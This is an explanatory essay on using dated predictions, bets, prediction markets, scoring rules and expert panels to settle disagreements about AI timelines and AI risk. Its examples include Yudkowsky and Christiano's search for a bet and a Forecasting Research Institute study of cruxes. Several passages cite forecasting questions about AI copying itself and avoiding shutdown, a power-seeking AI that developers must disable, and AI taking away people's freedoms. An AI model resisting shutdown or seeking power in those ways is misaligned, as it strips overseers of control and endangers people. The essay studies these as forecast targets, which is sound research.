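# Using dated predictions to settle disagreements about AI timelines and the attention of scientists

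## What a dated prediction can settle

An AI timeline is a person's set of probabilities for when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or effect. Well-informed people have timelines that differ by decades, and they also disagree about whether leading scientists will come to treat the risks of AI as serious. Some of them have tried to settle all or part of these disagreements with dated predictions. A dated prediction is the probability someone gives to an event happening by a stated date, when it will be clear whether it happened.

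*AI Timelines*, a written dialogue from 2023, illustrates the disagreement. In it, Habryka asked three people when AI systems would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that were fully remote at the time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI, gave a median of 4 years, meaning he thought this was about as likely as not to happen within 4 years. Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave 13 years, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch gave 40.

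Each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the question, and they agreed on a good deal. Cotra and Kokotajlo used the same sort of model, which estimates how much computing power it would take to train such a system and when somebody will have that much. Erdil gave a 50% chance that this sort of model captured most of what mattered, and expected to agree with Cotra if it did. After three hours they still disagreed, but all three endorsed a summary of their differences.

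Cotra explained why discussion did not settle the disagreement. Kokotajlo gave a fast scenario a 50% probability and Cotra gave it 25%, a gap Cotra called "literally one bit of evidence" that one of them saw and the other did not. Cotra added that it is easy to find a bit somewhere and hard to argue about whether it really is one. Robert Aumann proved that rational people cannot disagree if they have identical prior probabilities, know one another's current probabilities, and know one another to be rational. These three do not seem to have met the assumption of identical priors, which *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls problematic.

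An outcome did change Cotra's view. Around the time of the dialogue, Cotra began funding tests of AI agents on tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours, and expected AI to master them in two to three years. A little over a year later, one to one and a half years looked more likely, and Cotra's timeline shortened substantially. In the comments on *AI Timelines*, Cotra reported having also expected an AI assistant that could book flights and do simple shopping, which had not appeared. Cotra told Kokotajlo that if it had arrived too, their timelines would now match.

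### The parts of a dated prediction

Kokotajlo and Erdil once sketched a bet over dinner. Kokotajlo, a philosopher, has ideas for machine-learning experiments but does not write code, so he needs engineers to build them. He thought AI assistants would probably be able to stand in for the engineers within 4 years. Erdil, by Kokotajlo's account, thought they probably would not be able to within 15. If AI assistants still could not do this after 4 years, Kokotajlo would move towards Erdil's position, and if they could, Erdil would move towards his.

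The prediction has an event and a date but no probability, only the word "probably", which covers everything from 51% to near certainty. It lacks resolution terms, the written rules for what counts as the event happening. Kokotajlo wanted to carry out "most" of his ideas with assistants "basically" replacing engineers, and two honest people could read both words differently. The prediction also has no judge. A complete version, invented here for illustration, might be that by 31 December 2027, AI assistants will have written and debugged all the code for at least eight of ten experiments on a list that Kokotajlo deposits today. Kokotajlo would give this a 70% probability and Erdil 10%. A researcher whom both trust would read the logs and resolve the prediction in January 2028.

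### Odds, evidence and scores

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. So 75% is odds of 3 to 1, and 20% is odds of 1 to 4.

Suppose Ana thinks there is a 40% chance that an AI system passes a certain exam by the end of 2028, and Ben thinks 20%. Ana risks $30 to win $70 from Ben. On Ana's own view the expected gain is 0.4 × 70 − 0.6 × 30 = $10. In general, a person who risks *a* to win *b*, and who wins with probability *p*, gains on average when *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*a*, which rearranges to

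*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, 30% for Ana. Ben risks $70 to win $30, so he breaks even at a 70% chance that the system does *not* pass. He thinks that chance is 80%, so his expected gain is also $10. Any stakes that put Ana's break-even point between 20% and 40% will look good to both. But we learn little about Ana's estimate from the bet, because anyone above 30% would take it, including someone at 95%.

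Now take an onlooker, Cleo, who has no idea which of the two understands AI better. Bayes' rule tells Cleo what to do with the result, and in odds form it is short:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how probable one view made the outcome, divided by how probable the other view made it. If the system passes, the ratio is 40/20 = 2 in Ana's favour. Cleo started at even odds and should now be at 2 to 1, or 67%, that Ana's view is the better one. If it fails, the ratio is 80/60 in Ben's favour, and Cleo drops to 43% for Ana. People often measure such evidence in bits, by taking the logarithm of the ratio to base 2. A ratio of 2 is one bit, 4 is two bits, 8 is three. (Cotra's "one bit" was therefore a little low. Going from 25%, odds of 1 to 3, to even odds takes a ratio of 3, which is about 1.6 bits.)

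An outcome helps decide between two views only to the extent that their holders gave it different probabilities. The table shows this with four invented examples. In each, Cleo starts by giving view A a 50% probability.

| Probability on view A | Probability on view B | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 2 bits for A; Cleo at 80% | 2 bits for B; Cleo at 20% |
| 80% | 70% | 0.2 bits for A; Cleo at 53% | 0.6 bits for B; Cleo at 40% |
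| 10% | 1% | 3.3 bits for A; Cleo at 91% | 0.1 bits for B; Cleo at 48% |
| 60% | 60% | nothing; Cleo at 50% | nothing; Cleo at 50% |

The 10%-against-1% row matters a lot for AI because both sides think many of the disputed events are unlikely. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Despite that gap, reaching 2100 without a catastrophe would provide only about a third of a bit of evidence in the sceptics' favour. This is why people look for nearer events to predict.

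A prediction with a near date can help settle a disagreement only if the two sides' forecasts for that date differ. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel forecast when AI would succeed 80% of the time on eight-hour tasks. The tasks came from a benchmark by METR, an organisation that measures how long a software task (in human working time) AI can complete. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster (someone with a measured record of accurate forecasts) said 2028, and the public said 2037. But their forecasts for the longest task AI could complete at that success rate by the end of 2026 were 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours respectively. The actual figure, whatever it is, can hardly help us judge between the experts and the superforecasters, unless they differed a lot in how widely they spread their probability around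 those medians.

The same arithmetic helps show where the 2023 disagreement lay. Kokotajlo wrote a six-stage scenario that ran from a better model in early 2024 to superintelligence in late 2026, and he, Cotra and Erdil each gave their probability of AGI (artificial general intelligence, by whatever definition one prefers) by 2027 at each stage. By stage 4, millions of people treat an AI as a coworker and researchers at AI companies are said to be about twice as productive. Reaching that stage would raise Kokotajlo's probability from 50% to 90%, Cotra's from 20% to 75%, and Erdil's from 6% to 30%, which correspond to likelihood ratios of 9, 12 and about 7. They therefore roughly agreed on how strong the evidence from reaching stage 4 would be, at around three bits, but would still have disagreed widely afterward because their initial probabilities were so different.

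At stage 5, where AI does nearly all the research at its parent company, Erdil jumped to 95%, a further factor of about 44, while the other two moved by a factor of about 2. Some of that difference came from the wording, because Erdil had pictured an AI doing basically all the work of running a laboratory. He explained that he might update very little if it automated only the research. Kokotajlo later commented that the world had reached roughly stage 4, a few months behind the scenario.

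A bet compares two people on one event. To compare many people on many events, forecasters use scoring rules. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the system passes its exam, Ana scores (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36 and Ben scores (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. In base 2, Ana scores −1.32 and Ben scores −2.32, and the difference is the one bit from before.

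Under both the Brier and logarithmic rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes 70% expects a Brier score of 0.21 from reporting 70% and a worse score of 0.25 from reporting 90%. The logarithmic rule penalizes extreme confidence more heavily when it proves wrong. When an event happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% get almost the same Brier score (0.980 and 0.998), but the logarithmic score falls from −6.6 to −10, and a forecast of zero scores minus infinity.

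### Bets, markets and panels

A private bet needs only two people and pays the one on the right side of the agreed odds. The AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky made one about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Such a bet rewards you for finding someone whose probability is far from yours, and as Ana's case showed, you don't need to know your own very precisely.

The practice is older than the arguments about AI. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals of Ehrlich's choosing would be cheaper, after inflation, in 1990. All five were, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. Katherine Kiel and two colleagues later calculated that Simon would have won in only 38.4% of the possible periods between 1900 and 2008, so that decade is rather weak evidence about scarcity. Gwern's *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* describes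 Long Bets, a register for such wagers that the Long Now Foundation opened in 2002. Each side puts up the same sum, at least $200, for two years or more, and the winner's charity gets the money. The charity receives only half of the investment income, so it gives up more the longer the bet runs. In *Long Bets by Confidence Level*, jefftk (2019) calculated that for a bettor who is 60% sure, betting does better for charity only if the bet ends within about 6 years. The limit is 16 years at 75% and 32 years at 90%.

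A prediction market sells shares that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. Someone who pays 60 cents for a share that would pay a dollar risks 60 cents to win 40, and breaks even on average if the event has a 60% chance of happening, which is why people read the price as a probability. Polymarket and Kalshi use real money, and Manifold uses play money. Markets reward traders who know better than the current price, and those traders can collect early by selling once others agree with them. But markets reward long-term bets poorly. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* gives the example of a bettor who takes an even-odds bet and wins a century later, doubling their money when the stock market could easily have returned 10,000%.

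Forecasters on a platform such as Metaculus don't need a counterparty. They enter probabilities, revise them as news comes in, and earn points for accuracy. Metaculus also runs competitions with rankings and prizes. Under a plain Brier or logarithmic score, a forecaster who agrees with everyone else still gets credit for being right, whereas a trader who agrees with the market price expects no profit from trading. The stored records also help with distant questions, because readers can see what the forecasters with the best results on recent questions predict for 2100.

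Expert panels ask a chosen group the same questions, sometimes repeatedly, and rely more on members taking part and giving reasons than on what they gain from any one right answer. They show how opinions are spread across the group. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

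The same event can be the subject of a bet, a forecasting question and a market. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out the rules of a bet with Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which judges interview a machine and people and try to tell them apart. The two men meant it to be the first Long Bet. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the question to Metaculus, where 525 forecasters have put the probability at 85%. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* has stood at 60%. The gap may not mean much, because these are snapshots, perhaps from different months. The Manifold market also resolves to yes only if the Long Now Foundation announces that Kurzweil has won, so its traders are, strictly speaking, forecasting that announcement.

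### What the predictions are about

Most dated predictions in this field concern what AI systems can do, such as passing an exam or finishing an eight-hour task. In 2022, *How To Make Prediction Markets Useful For Alignment Work* complained that AI markets covered practically nothing else. Such events come soon and often have a number attached. But people can accept the number and still disagree about what follows from it, as METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) acknowledged about measurements of AI's ability to do AI research.

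Other predictions are about the economy. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives Erdil's median date for US economic growth above 5% a year as around 2055 to 2060. Official statistics can settle a prediction like this, and it is closer to what people care about, but settling it may take decades. How AI affects the economy is also a separate question from what AI is able to do. The 2023 dialogue asked when AI *could* do 99% of remote jobs, and Kokotajlo expected that actually replacing the workers would take longer.

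The remaining predictions concern what scientists will believe or do, which matters to anyone who thinks their attention affects how well the world handles the risks. For example, members of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel forecast when more than half of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists. The question defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming this agreement happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

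In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and two co-authors estimate that an "Automated Coder" would arrive in mid-2027 if progress kept to 75% of the pace in their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. Some of the gap between that date and the years given above for the panel's event is real disagreement, but the two events also differ. An Automated Coder is only an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, and it can exist without anyone recognising it. The panel's event also requires a majority of its members to recognise AGI, and they could be slow to do so.

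## Finding the event on which two people disagree

People who disagree about the distant future often have trouble finding a nearer event to bet on. In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano spent hours looking for one, with help from Cotra and several others. *More Christiano, Cotra, and Yudkowsky on AI Progress* is a transcript of part of the search.

Their underlying disagreement is about how suddenly AI will become powerful. Christiano expects AI to earn a lot of money, and visibly speed up economic growth, well before it could do anything as drastic as take over the world. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as inheriting this gradualist position from the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky thinks AGI could come from a few new ideas before most AI laboratories have paid for themselves, and that the world could end soon afterwards.

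### Why they expected the same next few years

Yudkowsky's explanation was that he and Christiano both predict the near future by extending current trends. Their stories start the same way, but Yudkowsky expects business as usual until a sharp end, while Christiano expects smooth growth that continues until it has transformed everything.

He imagined how an attempt to bet would go. Yudkowsky points to a trend, such as the shrinking time AI takes to go from matching people at a task to far surpassing them. Christiano offers to bet that the trend will continue. Yudkowsky protests that the trend fits his own view, and that Christiano ought to predict a constant time. Christiano answers that he can read a graph as well as anyone. They can't bet because both predict that the trend will continue.

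Near-term results can reveal little about which of two forecasts is right. Suppose two quantities both start at 1 and initially grow at 10% a year. The first keeps that growth rate, so it follows e^(0.1*t*). The second's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, so it follows 1/(1 − 0.1*t*) and becomes infinite in year ten. After one year they are at 1.105 and 1.111, about half a percent apart, so the outcome of a bet on that year's figure would depend mostly on measurement error. After five years they are at 1.65 and 2, and after nine at 2.5 and 10.

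Yudkowsky also argued that the end point is easier to predict than the path. One of his defenders later compared this to space travel, where someone who knew physics could have predicted that people would one day send a probe to the Moon, but not in which year, or what rockets would be able to do in five years. Yudkowsky's own example was the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which flew when earlier machines had not. Historians can fit it into a story about travel and industry, but he doubted that anyone at the time could have used such a story to predict it.

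Cotra answered on Christiano's behalf that the first flight changed very little. Aircraft transformed travel only after decades of investment by people trying hard to improve things like the cost per mile. On this view, AI's equivalent of the first flight has already happened, perhaps with AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that greatly improved image recognition, and we are now in the decades of investment that follow. Carl Shulman, another participant, added that single ideas have rarely produced huge jumps in any technology, including computer science. Expecting one just as AI starts to speed up its own development means expecting a "separate, additional miracle".

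Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger was unconvinced that the record of bridges and steamships is evidence about whether a much better algorithm is within reach, since the answer would be the same whatever had happened to bridge lengths. If he is right, much near-term evidence is irrelevant, but if Shulman is right, it matters, and the two sides should be able to find something to bet on.

### Betting on small differences

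Christiano offered to bet on anything. Yudkowsky had often said that events surprise people who think like Christiano. Christiano argued that if this was true, there must be forecasts on which Yudkowsky would do better. He suggested forecasting AI benchmark scores in one, two or five years, total investment in AI, the value of AI companies, and even progress in solar power. He expected to find many modest disagreements but no dramatic ones.

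Modest disagreements can add up. Suppose Christiano gives each of a set of events a 60% chance and Yudkowsky gives each 40%. If Christiano's figure is the right one, each outcome provides on average

0.6 × log₂(60/40) + 0.4 × log₂(40/60) ≈ 0.12 bits

in his favour. He would need about 26 such events to expect three bits. That assumes the events are independent, and events in AI are not, because one good idea can move a dozen benchmarks at once.

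Cotra proposed that Yudkowsky and Christiano bet on how many of a basket of performance measures would improve faster than their past trend within two or three years. Yudkowsky worried about what would count as a break in a trend. He also expected benchmark trends to hold up, partly because researchers work towards the benchmarks. He thought people's general sense of how intelligent a system is would be harder to fool, but also much harder to measure and bet on. So he disagreed with Christiano least about the things that were easiest to bet on.

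Yudkowsky suggested that he and Christiano begin more loosely, by asking which events would feel more like living in one person's world than the other's. If somebody invested more than $50 billion in a single model, he would feel slightly more as though he lived in Christiano's world. A $10 trillion model would count much more, as would fairly good programmers ordinarily earning $20 million a year. He acknowledged that because these events have no dates, they could prove Christiano right but never him.

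They made more progress by looking at past events that one of them thought should not happen again. Christiano said he would be surprised if a clever new idea helped more than spending four times as much on computing power. Yudkowsky asked about the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Christiano looked up the original paper and found that, for translation, the gain was more like a hundredfold from English to German and tenfold from English to French. He accepted this as evidence against his view and said he expected such gains to shrink as a field gets more crowded. He said it would be "a significant strike against Paul" if the AI company DeepMind matched Google Brain's translation quality the following year with a tenth of the computing power.

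Yudkowsky tested whether this would work as a bet by imagining a case. In 2023 DeepMind releases a superb translator, with a graph showing that it reaches the previous best result with a twelfth of the computing power. But the previous best is a year old, and the new system also uses a technique that the old one lacked, so it is unclear whether the result counts. Both men thought it unlikely that a company would publish clean figures at all. They did disagree, but neither could see how an outsider would judge who was right. All these discussions produced one formal bet, about the Mathematical Olympiad.

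### The complaint that such a view cannot lose

Some people see reluctance to make near-term bets as a way to protect a theory from being tested. Christiano made a fairly mild version of this complaint. He could accept that he and Yudkowsky agreed about everything short of AGI, but he thought that in that case Yudkowsky should stop saying events had shown gradualists wrong, and should not say in five years that the world had gone as Yudkowsky expected.

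Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had debated Yudkowsky separately, had also asked him for advance predictions, and the last of the published discussions, between Shah and Yudkowsky, starts from that exchange. Yudkowsky argued that bold advance predictions are a fair standard for Newton's theory of gravity but not for probability theory or calculus. He said nobody should have asked Newton to prove the worth of calculus by pointing to something valuable it had produced, and that one should ask instead whether the planets really behave as the equations assume. Ngo agreed about calculus, because its use in mechanics is defined clearly enough to leave little room for confusion. But he could not tell whether Yudkowsky's central concept was precise enough to predict anything, and he thought that asking for predictions, like asking for bets, helps separate real predictions from explanations made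 up afterwards.

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, complained more bluntly that people rarely bet or give numbers on existential risk from AI. Turner mentioned a recent attempt to operationalize a bet with Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, which "went nowhere". To operationalize a claim is to replace it with an event that people can observe and judge. This is Turner's side of the story, told in one sentence without terms or odds, so we can't tell from it whether the two failed to find an event or failed to agree on odds.

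Turner said much the same of Christiano's attempts to bet with Yudkowsky. A defender of Yudkowsky objected that Yudkowsky had repeatedly asked Christiano to list many concrete predictions and had offered to bet against the list as a whole, since someone who finds the future less predictable should expect a confident list to do badly. Turner replied that only Christiano would be taking a risk, because his list would be compared with some baseline in Yudkowsky's head.

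Yudkowsky can resolve the objection by writing the baseline down. Suppose Christiano lists ten trends and gives each a 90% chance of continuing. Yudkowsky has no rival prediction for any of them, but he expects trends to break more often than Christiano does, so he gives each 75%. Under the logarithmic score, Christiano gains log₂(90/75) = 0.26 bits on Yudkowsky for each trend that continues and loses log₂(25/10) = 1.32 bits for each that breaks. Christiano finishes about one bit ahead if nine trends continue, and Yudkowsky finishes about half a bit ahead if eight do. The claim that the world is "less predictable than you think" can therefore be scored like any other forecast, provided the person making it puts a number on it.

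Part of the trouble may be that people picture the future differently. In the discussion thread for *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, Christiano wrote that he keeps a broad spread of possible worlds in mind and can give a probability for almost any question, "rather than bailing with 'the future is hard to predict'". A commenter called Vaniver described a different habit of keeping a handful of detailed scenarios, each definite about some things and vague about the rest. Someone with this habit will happily bet on the definite things but see little point in betting on the vague ones. Two such people who leave different things vague could disagree deeply and still have trouble finding a bet that both think worthwhile.

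Yudkowsky's argument about end points seems sound, since people do sometimes know where a process will finish without knowing its course. But if nothing that happens in the next few years can be evidence against his view, then he also can't use the surprises of the past few years as evidence for it, as he had been doing with some of them.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 2021, Yudkowsky looked for an event that he could imagine happening well before the economy changed much, and that Christiano would regard as a side issue. He suggested a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that an automated proof would come before sustained growth of 7% a year in world output, and guessed that Yudkowsky would say over 90%.

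Yudkowsky's number was much lower. The proof could come first, the growth could come first, or the world could end before either. He was confident that the growth would not come first, but he gave the proof only about a 65% chance of arriving before the end of the world if the end was far off, and 40% if it was within about five years. The third possibility is also awkward for betting, because nobody could collect the winnings.

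On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model Claude. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reported that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs, and that two independent groups confirmed it the next day. Sustained growth of 7% had not arrived by then. With Yudkowsky at 40% to 65% and Christiano at 33%, the likelihood ratio is between 1.2 and 2. The outcome is therefore between a quarter of a bit and one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. Even this may overstate the evidence. Christiano said in their next conversation that a proof would not surprise him much, since 7% growth would come late enough to leave plenty of time for one.

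Yudkowsky treated the proof as far more than a quarter of a bit of evidence. Zvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as calling it the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as the "coal mine canary" for dangerous AI. In 2021, however, Yudkowsky had declined to insist on this bet, partly because existing methods might solve the problem while AGI was still several big ideas away. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* sets out two readings of the proof: superintelligence may be close, or this sort of ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

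The word "automated" is also ambiguous. Alpöge wrote that he had guided the work to the right setting, after which Claude far outpaced him. A judge could reasonably rule either way on whether that was an automated proof, so if the two men had bet on it, they would now be arguing about who won.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

Yudkowsky and Christiano talked to each other to find an event on which they disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried to search systematically in the Forecasting Research Institute study mentioned in the previous section. In April and May 2023 they ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

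The researchers recruited eleven sceptics, who thought an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was very unlikely. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts in the field. The eleven worried participants were all experts, whom the researchers found through the effective altruism community and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. For eight weeks the two groups read background material, made forecasts and argued in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

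Their main task was to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's view on the larger dispute. The researchers wanted cruxes that would mostly resolve by 2030. The best crux was the one people expected to change their views the most, after weighting each possible change by how likely that answer was.

Neither group's median forecast moved much during the eight weeks. The sceptics' went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's went from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the project's arguments were not what had changed their minds. The researchers considered four explanations for the continued disagreement.

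The first explanation was that the participants had not tried hard enough or had misunderstood one another. The researchers found moderate evidence against this, since participants had spent many hours on the project and could summarise the other side's arguments well. But a reader of the study noticed that the sceptics' summary of the worried group's position left out the point that group had put first in its own summary, that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

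The second explanation, that the groups expected different things by 2030, matters most for betting, but it mostly failed. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown without help. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments for AI risk but said that a real demonstration would shift their views. The worried group would relax somewhat if years went by without one. Even so, the researchers expected one of the top cruxes to close the gap between the median pair of participants by only about 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7, or roughly 5%. The near-term economic effects of AI, and progress in many of its abilities, were even weaker cruxes.

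There was substantial evidence for a third possibility, that the groups differed about the longer run. Both expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried. But the worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years, including extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery, at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether things would go badly was therefore about timing.

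The researchers asked whether the two groups saw the world differently, and often they did. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the fact that humans drove many large mammals extinct on most continents. The worried participants were also more willing to trust arguments with many steps. A commenter suggested that this may follow from their position, because anyone who predicts a break with history needs an argument for it, while a sceptic can cite the historical record.

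Some readers were unsurprised by the lack of movement. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten objected that forecasters picked for being very sceptical and experts picked for being very worried will stay that way. The objection seems fair, and it means we can't learn from the study how often arguments change the minds of people with moderate views. It is less of a problem for finding cruxes, which requires people who disagree. One of the sceptics also commented there that their group regarded even a 0.1% risk as frighteningly high.

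### Why one question closes so little of the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues remarked that if a single question could be expected to settle a large disagreement, people would already disagree less. A little algebra bears this out. Say that the worried person gives the crux probability *q*₁ and the sceptic gives it *q*₂. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be their swings, meaning the difference between what each would believe about catastrophe after a yes and after a no. An onlooker who puts the crux halfway between *q*₁ and *q*₂ expects the gap to narrow by

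½ (*q*₁ − *q*₂)(*s*₁ + *s*₂).

An onlooker should expect a crux to narrow a disagreement substantially only if the two people give it very different probabilities and the answer would change their views a lot. If they give it the same probability, the onlooker should expect no narrowing, however much the answer would move them.

An invented pair starts at the study's final medians. The worried person is at 20%, gives the crux a 40% chance, and would move to 26% after a yes and 16% after a no. The sceptic is at 0.12%, gives the crux a 10% chance, and would move to 1% after a yes and about 0.02% after a no. The expected narrowing is ½ × 0.3 × (10 + 1), or about 1.6 points of an initial gap of about 20.

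The same pair illustrate a weakness of measuring disagreement in percentage points. After a yes, the gap between their estimates widens from 20 points to 25, even though the sceptic's estimate has risen eightfold. But the ratio of the worried person's estimate to the sceptic's falls from about 170 to 26. After a no, the gap narrows to 16 points while the ratio grows to about 800. The 5% figure therefore partly reflects the choice of measure, and a dramatic yes might do more to bring the sides together than that figure suggests.

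The most informative cruxes mostly differed between the two groups. Worried participants wanted to know about progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. But one highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. This is some reason to predict what experts will believe, though part of the effect may just be that people follow their peers.

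### Growing questions from interviews

The second method aims to produce better questions rather than agreement. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers at the same institute interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. They first asked each person for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which they defined as AI helping to bring the population below 5,000.

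They then asked for an event that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would shift this probability a lot. The interviewee could also suppose that the event had happened and name a further one that would matter in that case. The answers therefore form a branching tree, and the 10% may be conditional on an earlier branch. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with full resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters gave a probability for each question and said how likely they would consider extinction after a yes and after a no.

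From these numbers one can calculate the question's value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to change their view. The logarithmic score from the previous section offers one way to do it. (Another scoring rule would give different figures.) A forecaster who believes *p* expects a penalty of

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

If the forecaster gives the crux probability *q*, and would believe *p*₁ after a yes and *p*₀ after a no, then the value of the question is the expected fall in that penalty:

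value = *H*(*p*) − [*q* *H*(*p*₁) + (1 − *q*) *H*(*p*₀)].

Knowing for certain whether extinction will happen would reduce the penalty to zero, so no question can be worth more than *H*(*p*). Dividing a question's value by *H*(*p*) expresses it as a percentage of this maximum.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, which holds the data and code for the earlier study, gives a simple example in which Eve puts the chance of catastrophe at 3% and the chance of a cyberattack that kills or injures at least a hundred people before 2030 at 15%. If the attack happened, she would still put the chance of catastrophe at 3%, so the cyberattack question doesn't help her estimate that chance, however important cyberattacks may be in themselves.

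A question is worth something if, for example, a sceptic again at 0.12% would raise the estimate fivefold, to 0.6%, after an event with a 10% chance. To be consistent, the sceptic must lower the estimate to 0.067% if the event does not happen. The expected penalty is 0.0134 bits now, 0.0529 after a yes and 0.0080 after a no. The average of the last two, weighted by their chances, is 0.0125, so the question is worth about 0.0009 bits, or 6.6% of the maximum. If the event had a one-in-a-thousand chance and caused the same fivefold jump, the question would be worth about 0.05% of the maximum.

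That 6.6% is close to the best average score in the study. The researchers compared 13 of their questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms, and these were the top five of each, as rated by the superforecasters:

| Question | Where it came from | Average share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual, by 2050 | Interviews | 6.34% |
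| AI systems take away many people's basic freedoms or access, by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning, by 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable a power-seeking AI, by 2050 | Interviews | 1.59% |
| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible, by 2030 | Interviews | 1.37% |
| Success of "superalignment" | Platform | 0.28% |
| The Kurzweil–Kapor bet on the Turing test | Platform | 0.27% |
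| Brain emulation | Platform | 0.23% |
| Parity between human and machine intelligence | Platform | 0.14% |
| Restrictions on computing power | Platform | 0.13% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. McCaslin and colleagues put the chance of a difference this large arising by luck at 2.5%. The comparison is a little unfair to the platforms, because their users choose questions that interest them and are not trying to predict extinction. But it suggests that these forecasters would learn almost nothing about the risk from famous questions such as the Turing test bet, whichever way they resolve.

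The ranking is uncertain because there were only eight raters. They also had to guess quickly at tiny probabilities of events decades away. The scores depend on how the raters think they would react to an event, which may be quite different from how they would react if it happened. The 10% rule also discourages interviewees from naming unlikely events that would badly undermine one side's view. Rosenberg and colleagues suggested looking for these separately, and called them "red and green flags".

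Most of the questions from the adversarial collaboration resolve in 2030, and two of the five best from the interviews run until 2050. A question can resolve early only if the answer is yes. The researchers had to define what would count as a yes, sometimes at length. The question about lost freedoms resolves to yes if, for example, AI systems in some country freeze assets affecting at least 1% of the population for over a year, or keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

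## Writing terms that can be judged on the date

Once two people have found an event they disagree about, they have to write down what will count as that event. Metaculus compares resolution terms to a legal contract. If two forecasters read the terms carefully and reach different but reasonable interpretations, one of them will probably get a bad score through no fault of their own. The forecasts are also less useful to readers, because they answer two different questions.

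### From a claim to a set of terms

Suppose Dora says AI will wipe out call-centre work, and Finn doubts it. To bet on it, they need to agree on an event, a threshold, a population, a date, a source, rules for odd cases, a judge, and a plan in case the source disappears.

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend checking the event with Philip Tetlock's Clairvoyance Test. An event passes if someone who could see the future could say definitively whether it happened. A clairvoyant could count the people doing call-centre work, but could not say whether that work had been "wiped out". Metaculus gives "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as an example of a question that does poorly on the test. People who skip this step may find at the end that the result of their bet depends on what a word means.

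Dora and Finn settle on a fall of one half. Extreme thresholds tend to make poor questions. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* warns against asking when AI could do 100% of jobs, because a few odd jobs may be hard to automate for uninteresting reasons, and asking about 99.999% instead could give a very different date. A threshold also has to be measurable. Adler (2025), in *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions*, describes asking four chatbots for forecasting questions about the war in Ukraine. One chatbot's question used a threshold of 50% for sanctions, with no way to work out what half of the sanctions would be.

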